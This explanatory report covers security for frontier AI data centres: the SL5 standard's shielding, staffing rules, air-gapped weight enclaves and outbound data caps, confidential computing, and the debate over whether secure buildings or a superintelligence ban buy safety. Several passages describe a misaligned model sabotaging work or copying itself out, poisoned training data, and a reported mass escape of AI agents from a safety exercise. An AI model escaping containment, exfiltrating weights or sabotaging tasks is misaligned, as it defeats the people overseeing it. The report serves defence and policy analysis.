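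The racks that handle protected models need a second layer of shielding. This layer must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through. It guards against a fault in the outer shield and against an AI system that deliberately uses its hardware as a transmitter. The standard also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing equipment from Red Zones, since any of them could carry information out.

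People enter a high-security data centre through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody has followed them in. They also prove their identity in more than one way, which makes it harder for staff to share passes.

Sensors cover every entry point and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock up all secret material when they leave, and within five minutes if they do not. Servers cannot run inside a safe, so the five-minute limit presumably applies to the computing halls. A remote site would then need its own guards, because the local police would be unlikely to arrive in time.

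At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, so that an employee who has taken a bribe cannot remove a drive or attach a device without a witness. Only holders of the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and one of them must continuously supervise anyone else who enters, including a supplier's repair technician. A large site needs constant maintenance, so it would need many cleared escorts.

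The two-person rule also applies to commands. Two people must approve copying or moving weights, and at least one must hold the top clearance. The standard suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone.

All of these rules depend on the company knowing whom to trust. Employees would fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months, with the most frequent checks for the most sensitive jobs. But a private company cannot search government intelligence files. The standard calls private vetting "inherently limited" and says that government help may be necessary. Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the industry, which also depends heavily on foreign staff.

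### An isolated network with inner enclaves

The computers in the Red Zones form the SL5 Network, on which a laboratory would develop, train and run its protected models. The network is air-gapped, so a laboratory could not sell a protected model through an ordinary online service. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether laboratories could continue to run models for users at SL5 at all.

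The network can link several sites, such as a remote data centre and an office in a city, but the office then has to be a Red Zone too. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Any traffic from the systems that hold the weights must also travel through a hardened conduit with alarms, which ordinary SCIF rules require only for unencrypted traffic.

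Harris and Harris are more pessimistic about these links. Former cyber operators told them that even private fibre between data centres is highly vulnerable to established techniques. The encryption and conduits may protect against these techniques, but outsiders cannot tell because the details are not public.

An isolated laboratory still needs new data and software. These first go to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems, where automated tools scan them for malicious content. One danger is poisoned training data, which an attacker can design to plant a hidden weakness in a model. Suspicious items stay in quarantine for human review. This screening is one of the weaker parts of the design because, according to the standard, the best available detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

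The SL5 Network contains smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. They hold the weights and every system that has to read them, including those for training models, running them and studying their internal workings. Only approved and cryptographically signed programs can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers, and AI agents working for them, can try out less thoroughly checked code in restricted environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network, so the restrictions slow research less.

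The chips in an enclave provide another layer of protection. In an ordinary server, a host computer manages the AI chips and can usually read their memory. An enclave's chips must block this access even if an attacker controls the host. They encrypt the data they send one another, reject unsigned code, and prove their identity and configuration before receiving anything sensitive. They must also resist physical tampering, because the weights are unencrypted during a calculation. The laboratory would test a sample of the chips before accepting a delivery.

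### The cap on outgoing data

Some information has to leave the enclave, or the model inside would be useless. The standard therefore limits how fast data can flow out, using hardware that an intruder cannot override with software. A slow line can still carry a model's answers, which are far smaller than its weights. IAPS also points out that a spy could not memorise the weights.

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the line. For a 2-terabyte file and a line of 1 megabit per second:

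- 2 terabytes is 2 trillion bytes. Each byte has 8 bits, so the file contains 16 trillion bits.
- The line carries 1 million bits per second, so the transfer takes 16 million seconds.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 185 days.

The result changes in proportion to the speed of the line:

| Speed of outgoing line | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
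| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |

The 1 megabit cap is only an example, and under the standard each laboratory chooses its own based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. According to the standard, the cap works even if nobody notices the theft, but that is true only if the line is slow enough. An SL5 attacker can spend several years on an operation, much longer than the 185 days the theft would take at 1 megabit per second. To make the same theft last three years, the laboratory would have to lower the cap to about 170 kilobits per second. The weights might be out of date before the theft finished, but a laboratory would not want to rely on that.

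A thief who could compress the file to a quarter of its size would need 46 days to take it out. The standard also allows a laboratory to have several enclaves, and a thief who took half of the same model from each of two would halve the time needed. A laboratory should therefore set a single cap across all copies of a model.

Monitoring helps the defender a great deal. The estimate of 185 days is for a thief who uses the line's full capacity, which would block legitimate traffic and soon attract attention. The standard also requires laboratories to account for the data they send and to look for information hidden inside normal messages. If these measures limited the thief to 1% of the line's capacity, the theft would take about 50 years.

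The cap depends on the standard's stated assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If that is false, the laboratory needs other controls. A megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 English words a second, enough for about 2,000 people to receive ten words a second each. That would suit a team of researchers asking questions, but it could be far too little for thousands of AI agents exchanging code, images and experimental data with the rest of the network.

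The standard suggests ways to save capacity. Systems that use a lot of data can move inside the enclave, but must then follow its strict software rules. The enclave can send out only a model's answer, without the long reasoning that precedes it. A protected model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to run.

Training is harder to accommodate. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. To send more data than the cap allows, staff have to carry encrypted drives between enclaves. That works for moving a finished model, but not for training one model across distant sites, because the computers must exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The standard lists this as a key open question. Until somebody answers it, a laboratory that trains across several sites would have to fit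 the whole job into one of them, with enough power for all the chips.

The drives also create a route around the cap, so the laboratory has to guard them as carefully as the network.

### Open questions in the standard

Version 0.1 is an early draft, and Thiergart and colleagues expect to refine it substantially with help from laboratories, governments and data centre operators. The answers to several of the questions it lists would change the building itself. The right-hand column gives the likely consequences.

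| Open question | What it would affect |
|---|---|
| Does an enclave need its own racks, its own room or its own building? | Floor plan and total size |
| Do shielded racks need the full 100 decibels? | Rack design and cooling |
| Which TEMPEST category should apply to Red Zones? | Amount of shielding and distance from public areas |
| How should Red Zones separate shared power, cooling and fire suppression? | Amount of duplicate equipment |
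| How fast should the outgoing line be? | Which work has to move inside the enclave |
| How can a site keep running when an encryption device fails and shuts its link? | Number of spare devices and links |

An architect would need answers to most of these questions before drawing detailed plans, so nobody can yet precisely price a building that meets the standard. The Task Force wants construction to start early, but a laboratory that started today would have to guess the answers, and would probably choose the stricter, more expensive ones to be safe.

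The Task Force has also not settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or whether California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it has in mind. California is a serious problem because so many frontier researchers live there.

Inspection is also unresolved. The government normally accredits SCIFs, but version 0.1 lets a company's own security chief or site manager certify a Red Zone. The standard leaves open whether such a certificate would provide "meaningful security assurance". There is good reason to doubt it, since whoever signs works for a company that wants to open the building. Independent inspection would be more convincing, but the inspector would need the right clearances and knowledge of current attacks, which at present probably means a government agency.

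Chips may be the most serious uncertainty for the timetable. The Task Force does not know whether processors with all the required features will be available in time, or whether the checks on what those processors run will work for training and research. Laboratories can choose their own architects and guards, but they depend on a few chip makers whose other customers may not want these features. If suitable chips come late, a laboratory could finish its building by 2028 and still be unable to run it at SL5.

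## The case for hardening existing data centres and adding a few special ones

A less ambitious plan is to improve the security of existing data centres step by step and reserve the strictest protection for a small share of computing. It draws on new standards, security features that chip makers already sell, and a RAND design for a special-purpose site.

The plan is much cheaper than rebuilding everything. If, for illustration, the highest security added 50% to the price of a $40 billion, one-gigawatt data centre, protecting all of it would cost an extra $20 billion, while protecting 5% would cost $1 billion. On Bernstein's figures, that 5% would hold about 12,800 of Nvidia's newest chips, enough to run many copies of a frontier model.

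Hardening existing data centres is also quicker than building new ones. Owners will probably replace most of their servers within five or six years anyway, so they can install more secure chips in existing buildings as they do. They can change software and access rules even sooner.

Frontier companies also have to serve customers over the internet, which an air-gapped site like the one in the SL5 Standard cannot do. They therefore have to keep copies of the weights of any model they sell on networked machines, and those machines need better protection even if the companies also build air-gapped sites. This argument does not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which may be the ones most worth stealing.

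### Standards for ordinary sites

A company that wants to harden a data centre has no agreed list of what to do. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards, including ISO 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of a site where a single owner trains frontier models. Many of the standards' rules still apply, but nobody wrote them with AI training in mind. Operators therefore either treat the site as an ordinary data centre or improvise, and outsiders have no consistent way to check the result.

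The survey identifies six main gaps:

| Area | Why existing standards fall short |
|---|---|
| Network traffic | They concentrate on data entering and leaving the site, but in training most data moves between chips inside it, often with no point where anyone can inspect it |
| Management systems | An intruder who takes over one of these systems may be able to control the whole cluster |
| Hardware and its built-in software | Few companies make the specialised parts, so buyers have little power to demand better security |
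| Checkpoints | These regular saves of a model in training are backups, but each is also a copy that a thief could take |
| Detection and response | Inspecting traffic at such speeds may be infeasible, and stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time |
| Physical security and signal leaks | Few standards outside classified work ask for enough protection against leaking signals |

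Operators can make existing data centres more secure without constructing new buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's existing rules for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a document that adapts general rules to a particular setting. Meanwhile, operators can restrict access to checkpoints, isolate the management network and plan for events such as weight theft or a poisoned training run.

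NIST has begun with the computing side in its draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, which was open for public comment from July to September 2026. The draft advises operators to check every user, device and program continuously, even inside the network, and to require human approval before risky steps such as putting a new model into service.

They also recommend logging requests and answers to catch distillation, in which an attacker sends a model large numbers of queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Secure buildings don't prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the service much as a customer would, so a company that sells access to its models needs this defence as well.

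The draft is a modest start. It is voluntary for private companies, and it leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate NIST effort. An operator could therefore follow all its advice and still have a cooling plant that is easy to sabotage. On supply chains, IAPS wants the US Commerce Department to map where data centre components come from and to discourage operators from buying them from China.

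RAND appears to be developing a standard for SL3 security. NIST (2026) scheduled Jair Aguirre of RAND to present a "RAND SL3 Standard" at its July workshop on AI data centre security. The title suggests a detailed version of the SL3 measures in RAND's 2024 study. The leading laboratories are probably at about that level already, so the standard might change their practices only a little. But inspectors could use it to check companies' security, and companies with weaker security could use it as a target.

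Getting from there to SL4 is much harder, because adding more ordinary software and hardware is not enough. Confidential computing is the most promising method for getting an existing site part of the way.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing relies on a protected area in the hardware that even the server's operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a laboratory could use such an area to run a model on somebody else's computers. A typical sequence is:

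1. The laboratory encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. When a server starts, its hardware takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software that it loads.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key of its own, which shows that they come from a genuine machine.
4. The key service compares the fingerprints with an approved list and releases the decryption key only if they match.
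5. Software in the protected area decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Steps 2 to 4 are called attestation. They normally happen only at startup, so they do not slow individual requests. Attestation shows that a server is running the approved software, but not that the software is safe. If that software has a flaw that leaks the weights, the server will still pass.

Nvidia has extended the technology since RAND's 2024 study. Its Hopper generation could protect a single GPU, or a group of eight with unencrypted links between them. Blackwell encrypts those links. Nvidia says the current Vera Rubin generation protects a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

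The larger area matters because the weights of a frontier model take up several terabytes, while eight Blackwell B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. A Rubin rack puts nine times as many chips inside one boundary.

Nvidia also offers a "bare metal" version in which a laboratory runs and verifies dedicated machines itself, without having to trust the company that owns the infrastructure. That would suit laboratories such as OpenAI that depend on partners' data centres.

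Setting all this up takes skill. In an industry survey that VentureBeat cites, 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots, but 84% reported difficulty checking attestations.

### What it leaves out

Nvidia's chips encrypt the weights in some places, but not in the fast memory beside the processor, which holds them while a model runs. Access controls keep other programs out of that memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights there, explains that encrypting the memory would slow down every calculation. The memory is hard to tap because it is in the same package as the processor, but an attacker who got past the access controls could read the weights directly.

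Physical attacks are a bigger gap. The design described in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is meant to stop basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to eavesdrop on the connection between a GPU and the rest of the server. Its scope excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, so it does not cover a spy agency examining a stolen server in a laboratory or a saboteur cutting the power.

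For SL4 and SL5, RAND's 2024 study recommends confidential computing with protected areas in the hardware that resist physical attack, create and store their own keys, and run only audited and signed code. Under its published threat model, Nvidia's version does not meet the requirement for physical resistance against a determined state, so the building and its guards would have to provide the missing protection. Anthropic describes confidential computing as one component of its effort to secure weights, which seems about right.

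Outsiders also have trouble judging how good the protection is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's H100, says the closed design makes it difficult to tell whether the system would withstand various attacks. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that on the newer B300, a customer cannot verify the software that manages the switches between GPUs. The data centre's operator controls that software.

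### How much it slows the chips

Published measurements range from almost nothing to more than a third. The differences come mostly from the software and the type of work:

| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on four or eight B200 chips, tuned software | 1.5–3% |
| The same model on eight chips, with short answers | up to 14% |
| Running a model on one B200 chip, standard software | 35–39% |
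| Training on eight B200 chips | 10–13% |
| Running models on B300 chips, before fixes | 13–27% |
| Running a model on B300 chips, tuned software | 1–7.5% |

The B200 results come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Yin and Wang measured the B300 before fixes. The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which advertises "up to" 98% of normal speed. All three teams work for companies, so independent tests would be more reassuring.

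The chips calculate at almost full speed, which Yin and Wang measured at 99.8% of normal on a B300. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands in and out of the protected area, because the system has to encrypt each transfer and pass it through a shared holding area. On the B300, this cut the transfer rate from 55 gigabytes a second to 11.

The slowdown is greatest when a program sends many small commands. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a GPU one command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. Their test program imitated a model generating text and sent about 181 commands for each step, so each step took 2.4 times as long. When they bundled all 181 into one command, the step took only 4% longer. A company with good engineers can therefore avoid most of the slowdown when it runs finished models.

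Training is more difficult, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt them. Asad and Grunseid think better software cannot remove this slowdown. The slowdown rose to 24% with FP8, a less precise and normally faster kind of arithmetic that AI data centres increasingly use. In their test, however, FP8 was slower than the more precise format even without protection, so the setup may not have been well tuned.

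Results from eight chips are also a poor guide to frontier training, which links many thousands. With confidential computing on, the B200 cannot exchange data directly with the network, so data bound for another server has to go through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. A new protocol that brings network cards inside the protected area could remove this extra step, but their system did not support it yet. For now, the evidence for low overhead applies to running models, not to training them at full scale.

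### RAND's special-purpose site

Some specialists doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose data centre safe from a major state. Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a security consultant, conclude in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026) that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside" for a site that has to withstand such an attacker. They started with the losses that the site must prevent, listed every step in its work, and removed each step and feature that it could do without.

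Their choices closely match the secure inference data centre that RAND published in August 2026. Inference means running a model after its training has finished. The table sets out the main choices and their likely consequences:

| Design choice | Security benefit | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models only | Researchers need no access to the weights | Training and most experiments |
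| Fixed software | Engineers can check it thoroughly, and attackers cannot use updates to get in | Quick fixes and new features |
| One-way data links instead of ordinary networking | An intruder cannot hold a two-way connection | Web searches and live links to other systems |
| Tolerance for delays and interruptions | The site does not depend on a constant connection | Instant answers |
| Custom equipment | The parts lack features that an attacker could exploit | The price and availability of standard products |
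| Few people and restricted deliveries | Fewer chances to recruit an insider or bring in a tampered part | Fast repairs |

The one-way links are data diodes. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back. Requests enter through one diode and answers leave through another. Normal internet connections need a link in both directions, because the receiver has to confirm what has arrived. The outgoing diode could also carry stolen weights, so the operator still has to control what goes out.

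Because the design is simple, engineers can check it more thoroughly than would be practical in an ordinary data centre. RAND wants them to use formal methods for the most important parts, which means proving mathematically that a component behaves as its specification requires. Such proofs are far easier for a small circuit with one job than for a server with millions of lines of changing code.

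Maintenance could be a problem at a site that admits few people and few spare parts. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Such a site would have to leave broken chips in place for a while and buy extra chips at the start.

These limits explain why RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence analyst working with secret documents may accept a delay if nobody else can see the question, but most paying customers would use another service. Emergency response is a less obvious fit, since emergencies rarely tolerate delay. RAND presumably includes it because an attacker would find it hard to corrupt the model's answers.

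### Classified clouds as a precedent

Governments already pay technology companies to run separate, highly protected clouds, and these now include large amounts of AI computing. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, adding nearly 1.3 GW of capacity. Construction was to begin in 2026.

That comes to about $38 billion per GW, close to the price of an ordinary AI data centre. This does not show that secrecy adds little to the cost, because the $50 billion is a maximum, Amazon did not say how much of it would pay for security, and some of the capacity is for GovCloud, a service for sensitive but unclassified work.

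Amazon and Nvidia later announced plans for federal AI facilities with 100,000 GPUs (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). That is 5% of the two million GPUs in the headline, which is roughly the share of computing that this plan would put in special data centres. At Bernstein's prices for ordinary sites, the 100,000 GPUs and their buildings would cost around $9 billion with Blackwell chips or $15 billion with Rubin chips.

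Other classified projects are under way:

- Amazon opened a cloud region for work classified as Secret to approved defence contractors, according to Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*.
- The US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), set up a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear data.
- CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, will run its cloud inside accredited SCIF data centres with the defence contractor Leidos, as Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports.

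Amazon also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). The credits are a discount for customers, so they are weak evidence of construction costs.

Some commercial AI models already run on secure platforms. Under a 2024 deal, Amazon and the data analysis company Palantir supplied the platforms that host a commercial model for defence and intelligence users (Fortune, 2026). A laboratory can therefore supply a model for classified work without building its own secure site.

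The precedent is limited because permission to handle Secret information does not prove that a data centre meets SL5, which RAND compares to the protection of top-secret intelligence. These clouds also mainly protect the government's data, whereas an SL5 site must protect the model too, possibly from its own developers.

Other deals send models to more places. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announces that customers in regulated industries can run Anthropic's Claude models inside their own data centres. This keeps the customers' data on site, but Anthropic has to protect its models in more buildings, many of which it does not control. That makes hardware protection that works in an ordinary building more valuable.

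### Would training and research stay exposed?

The plan's main weakness is that a thief will look for the easiest copy of a model to steal. If a laboratory trains a model at SL3 and then runs it in an SL5 building, a hostile state can take the weights from the training site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly warn that unsecured backups can undo the protection of a running model.

A special site would still protect the users' questions and the accuracy of the answers. An intelligence agency may care more about those than about the weights, especially if it runs a model that anyone can download. But a special site is not enough for a laboratory that wants to keep its newest model from a rival state.

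Supporters have a partial answer for training. A training site has no public customers, so its owner can cut most outside connections without losing sales. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate its weights from the start of training, so that even the owner's staff cannot read them directly. Confidential computing might eventually make this practical, but someone must first show that it works across thousands of chips at a tolerable speed.

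Research ideas could be stolen under either plan. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, identify 44 ways to steal them, and a soundproof building blocks only some of these. Protecting research is therefore a weaker reason to construct new buildings than protecting weights.

The strength of this case depends a lot on how soon AI systems do most AI research. Once they do, researchers and AI agents will use the most valuable weights all day inside the research clusters, where a small separate site for finished models cannot protect them. If that is many years away, gradual hardening has time to work. A laboratory that expects this change within two or three years would be taking a large risk by relying on standards that are still in draft.

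## The case that a secure building buys too little safety

The case for building high-security data centres or hardening old ones assumes that better protection would make frontier AI much safer. Sceptics doubt this because staff carry research ideas out of the building, and because rivals can learn to reproduce a capability without stealing it. A secure building also does not make the AI inside it trustworthy. Some people conclude that companies should not build the most dangerous systems yet, however secure the data centre.

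Few people argue all of this at once. Much of the evidence comes from RAND and other supporters of stronger security.

### Ideas are harder to lock up than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the know-how that makes AI better or cheaper. The term covers ways to design and train a model, improve it after the main training run, and run it efficiently. A laboratory can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are also in code on researchers' computers, in design documents, in messages and in people's heads.

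For the study, experts in AI research and security rated how feasible each of 44 attack methods would be for each class of attacker. They worried most about spies who work through people, for example by bribing staff, planting job candidates or getting researchers to talk too freely. Several methods, such as using exposed passwords or learning secrets from a former employee, looked feasible even for an amateur with $1,000. These methods succeed because of the defender's mistakes, and a stronger building would not correct most of those mistakes.

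Six of the 44 methods are not in RAND's 2024 list of ways to steal weights. One of the six is reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder. A spy could use this only as a small step in a larger operation to steal weights, but it might be enough to steal an idea.

Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Workshop participants said the attention mechanism, the central idea behind modern language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

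Strong protection for ideas therefore mostly means restricting people. At the fourth of RAND's five levels for insights, a laboratory limits staff's foreign travel, requires them to report relationships and makes them take holidays, so that irregularities might surface while they are away. The fifth level bans remote work on the protected ideas, adds on-site living quarters and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule is awkward because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different projects.

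These levels also require shielded, soundproof rooms. Some experts with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether such rooms were worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against a state.

Protecting the weights is still useful. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers. A secure building could therefore keep a finished model from a criminal gang that could never train one. Weights also reveal some of the methods used to train them, so guarding the weights helps protect those methods.

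But a gang is an SL3 attacker, and an SL5 building is meant to stop the most capable states. Those states are also the most likely to have laboratories that can use stolen ideas. Good ideas can even make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing, partly through better algorithms. However, DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

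A secure building could provide more safety once AI systems do most of the research. If AI agents developed new methods inside an isolated network, fewer people would know those methods, and the building would protect a larger share of them. Some staff would still have to understand the work well enough to direct it, and they could leak what they knew.

### How much time secrecy buys

Even a perfectly kept secret loses value as others find their own way to the same result. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, sets out a RAND model of this process. It concerns any attempt to keep a dangerous AI capability away from untrustworthy actors:

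1. A developer demonstrates a new capability. The cost of reproducing it then tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.
2. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once the cost is lower, the actor has a reason to acquire it.
3. As the cost keeps falling, more actors reach this point.
4. Demand moves further above the level of access that the authorities are willing to tolerate.
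5. The authorities have to monitor and stop more and more actors. Control fails if this becomes more than they can sustain.

Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence two of them, so it is not inevitable. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing buy time in this model by making the capability more expensive to acquire. A secure building does much the same by making theft more expensive. An actor who can no longer steal the model has to reproduce it, and may have to wait until that becomes affordable. If reproduction costs *C* at first and the cost halves every *h* months, an actor with a budget of *B* has to wait for:

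h × log₂(C ÷ B) months

Suppose that reproducing a model costs $1 billion at first. In the middle column of the table, the cost is assumed to halve every eight months, the past rate of savings from better algorithms. In the last column, cheaper chips are assumed to shorten the halving time to six months.

| Budget | Wait if the cost halves every 8 months | Wait if it halves every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
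| $500 million | 8 months | 6 months |
| $100 million | 27 months | 20 months |
| $10 million | 53 months | 40 months |
| $1 million | 80 months | 60 months |

These rough figures leave out the time needed to hire skilled staff and train the model, so the real waits would probably be longer. But an actor with $1 billion would not have to wait for the price to fall. An SL5 building, which has to stop the richest attackers, may therefore delay them the least.

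Leaked ideas would shorten the wait further. Researchers described a tenfold gain in training efficiency to Harris and Harris. At the eight-month rate, learning how to achieve that gain would save a rival 27 months, which is the whole wait for an actor with $100 million.

Some actors will not have to reproduce anything, because another developer may publish a similar model. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reopened a year's worth of policy arguments. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. Once such a model is public, a secure building around an equally capable American model would do little to keep the capability from anyone.

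Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay free to download. If they don't, terrorists and small states would have to wait longer for powerful models, but the Chinese government would not.

How much the delay is worth depends on the danger. In a race between states, a delay is valuable if it preserves a lead. At the eight-month rate, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing by about 15 a year. If both continued, a rival who waited 27 months to reproduce a model would be behind the frontier by a factor of about 400 in effective computing. By then the secure site would hold a much newer model, so it could protect a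 lead for as long as the laboratory kept making progress.

A model's age hardly matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so when it is three years old. A secure site therefore only postpones the harm unless someone builds defences further downstream. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build them, especially controls on the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, these might include certain laboratory materials.

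### An untrustworthy AI in a secure building

An AI system is useful only if its outputs reach people, so some of them have to leave even the most isolated building. A cap on outgoing data limits how much leaves, but it doesn't keep out bad advice, because a misleading recommendation can be as short as a sound one.

The first version of the SL5 Standard has no measures specifically for a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences against sabotage or self-copying by such a model "substantially overlap" with those against hostile states, and that later versions will probably address misaligned AI more directly.

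The overlap is convincing for copying, because an air gap and a slow outgoing line hinder it in both cases. It is much less convincing for sabotage, because a model could carry that out through its assigned work. Requiring two people to approve a step helps only if at least one of them can spot the problem.

A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof even if its author can't be trusted. An automated AI laboratory would produce work that is much harder to check, such as a plan for training the next model. The laboratory would need skilled people and separate computing to examine that work, which would take time and money but wouldn't require a special building.

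Containment can also fail outright. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Physical isolation should make escapes much harder, which is a good reason to use it when testing systems whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict, even if it cannot make their work trustworthy.

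Harris and Harris, who want a new high-security site, admit that it may be impossible to meaningfully control superintelligence. They want a national project to test the best control methods and take the results into account when deciding what to develop and when. But they want the project to move fast because they consider Chinese laboratories serious competitors. If the tests went badly, the project would have to choose between slowing down and running a system it could not control.

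### The case for not building such systems yet

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and a building can contain it only for a while, the safest course may be not to create it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban its creation by law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by Sanders's office on 3 September 2026, presented their bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September.

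*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Read literally, the first part could apply to some existing systems, since AI already matches people at many cognitive tasks.

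The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. The new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

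Some AI company employees support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Cappelletti considered the bill very unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, which sits until January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but said it preferred a more measured approach.

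In March 2026, Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The September bill restricts AI systems instead of buildings, so it better addresses the worry about control. A company could train a dangerous model in an existing data centre, and a halt to construction could also block a site meant to make AI safer.

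The main objection to a pause in one country is that others would continue. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy, but the pause would not wait for them. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a statement from Sanders's office, cites the laboratory heads Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying they would slow down if others did.

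Countries would then need a way to check on one another. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that this problem makes limits on frontier AI fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives some reasons. Anyone with the weights can copy them instantly, developers can hide training runs, and testing for a dangerous capability means first developing a system that might have it.

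Large data centres are easier to monitor than software. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the buildings and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require owners to hand over usage records. Special chips could also prove what kind of work they did without revealing the details. The article proposes this as a way for the United States and China to get warning of each other's progress, which is less ambitious than enforcing a limit.

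Sytsma's model also poses a problem for a ban. If the amount of computing needed to build a forbidden system keeps falling, inspectors who start with a few companies will eventually have to watch many more. A ban might slow this by discouraging research into better algorithms, but chips would probably keep improving for other uses.

### A pause would need security too

Models could still be stolen during a pause, and a rival that took the weights of the best one could continue from where the paused laboratory had stopped. A pause might even make theft more attractive, because a model stays near the frontier for longer when its developer is not making a better one. For the same reason, a thief could take longer to extract the file.

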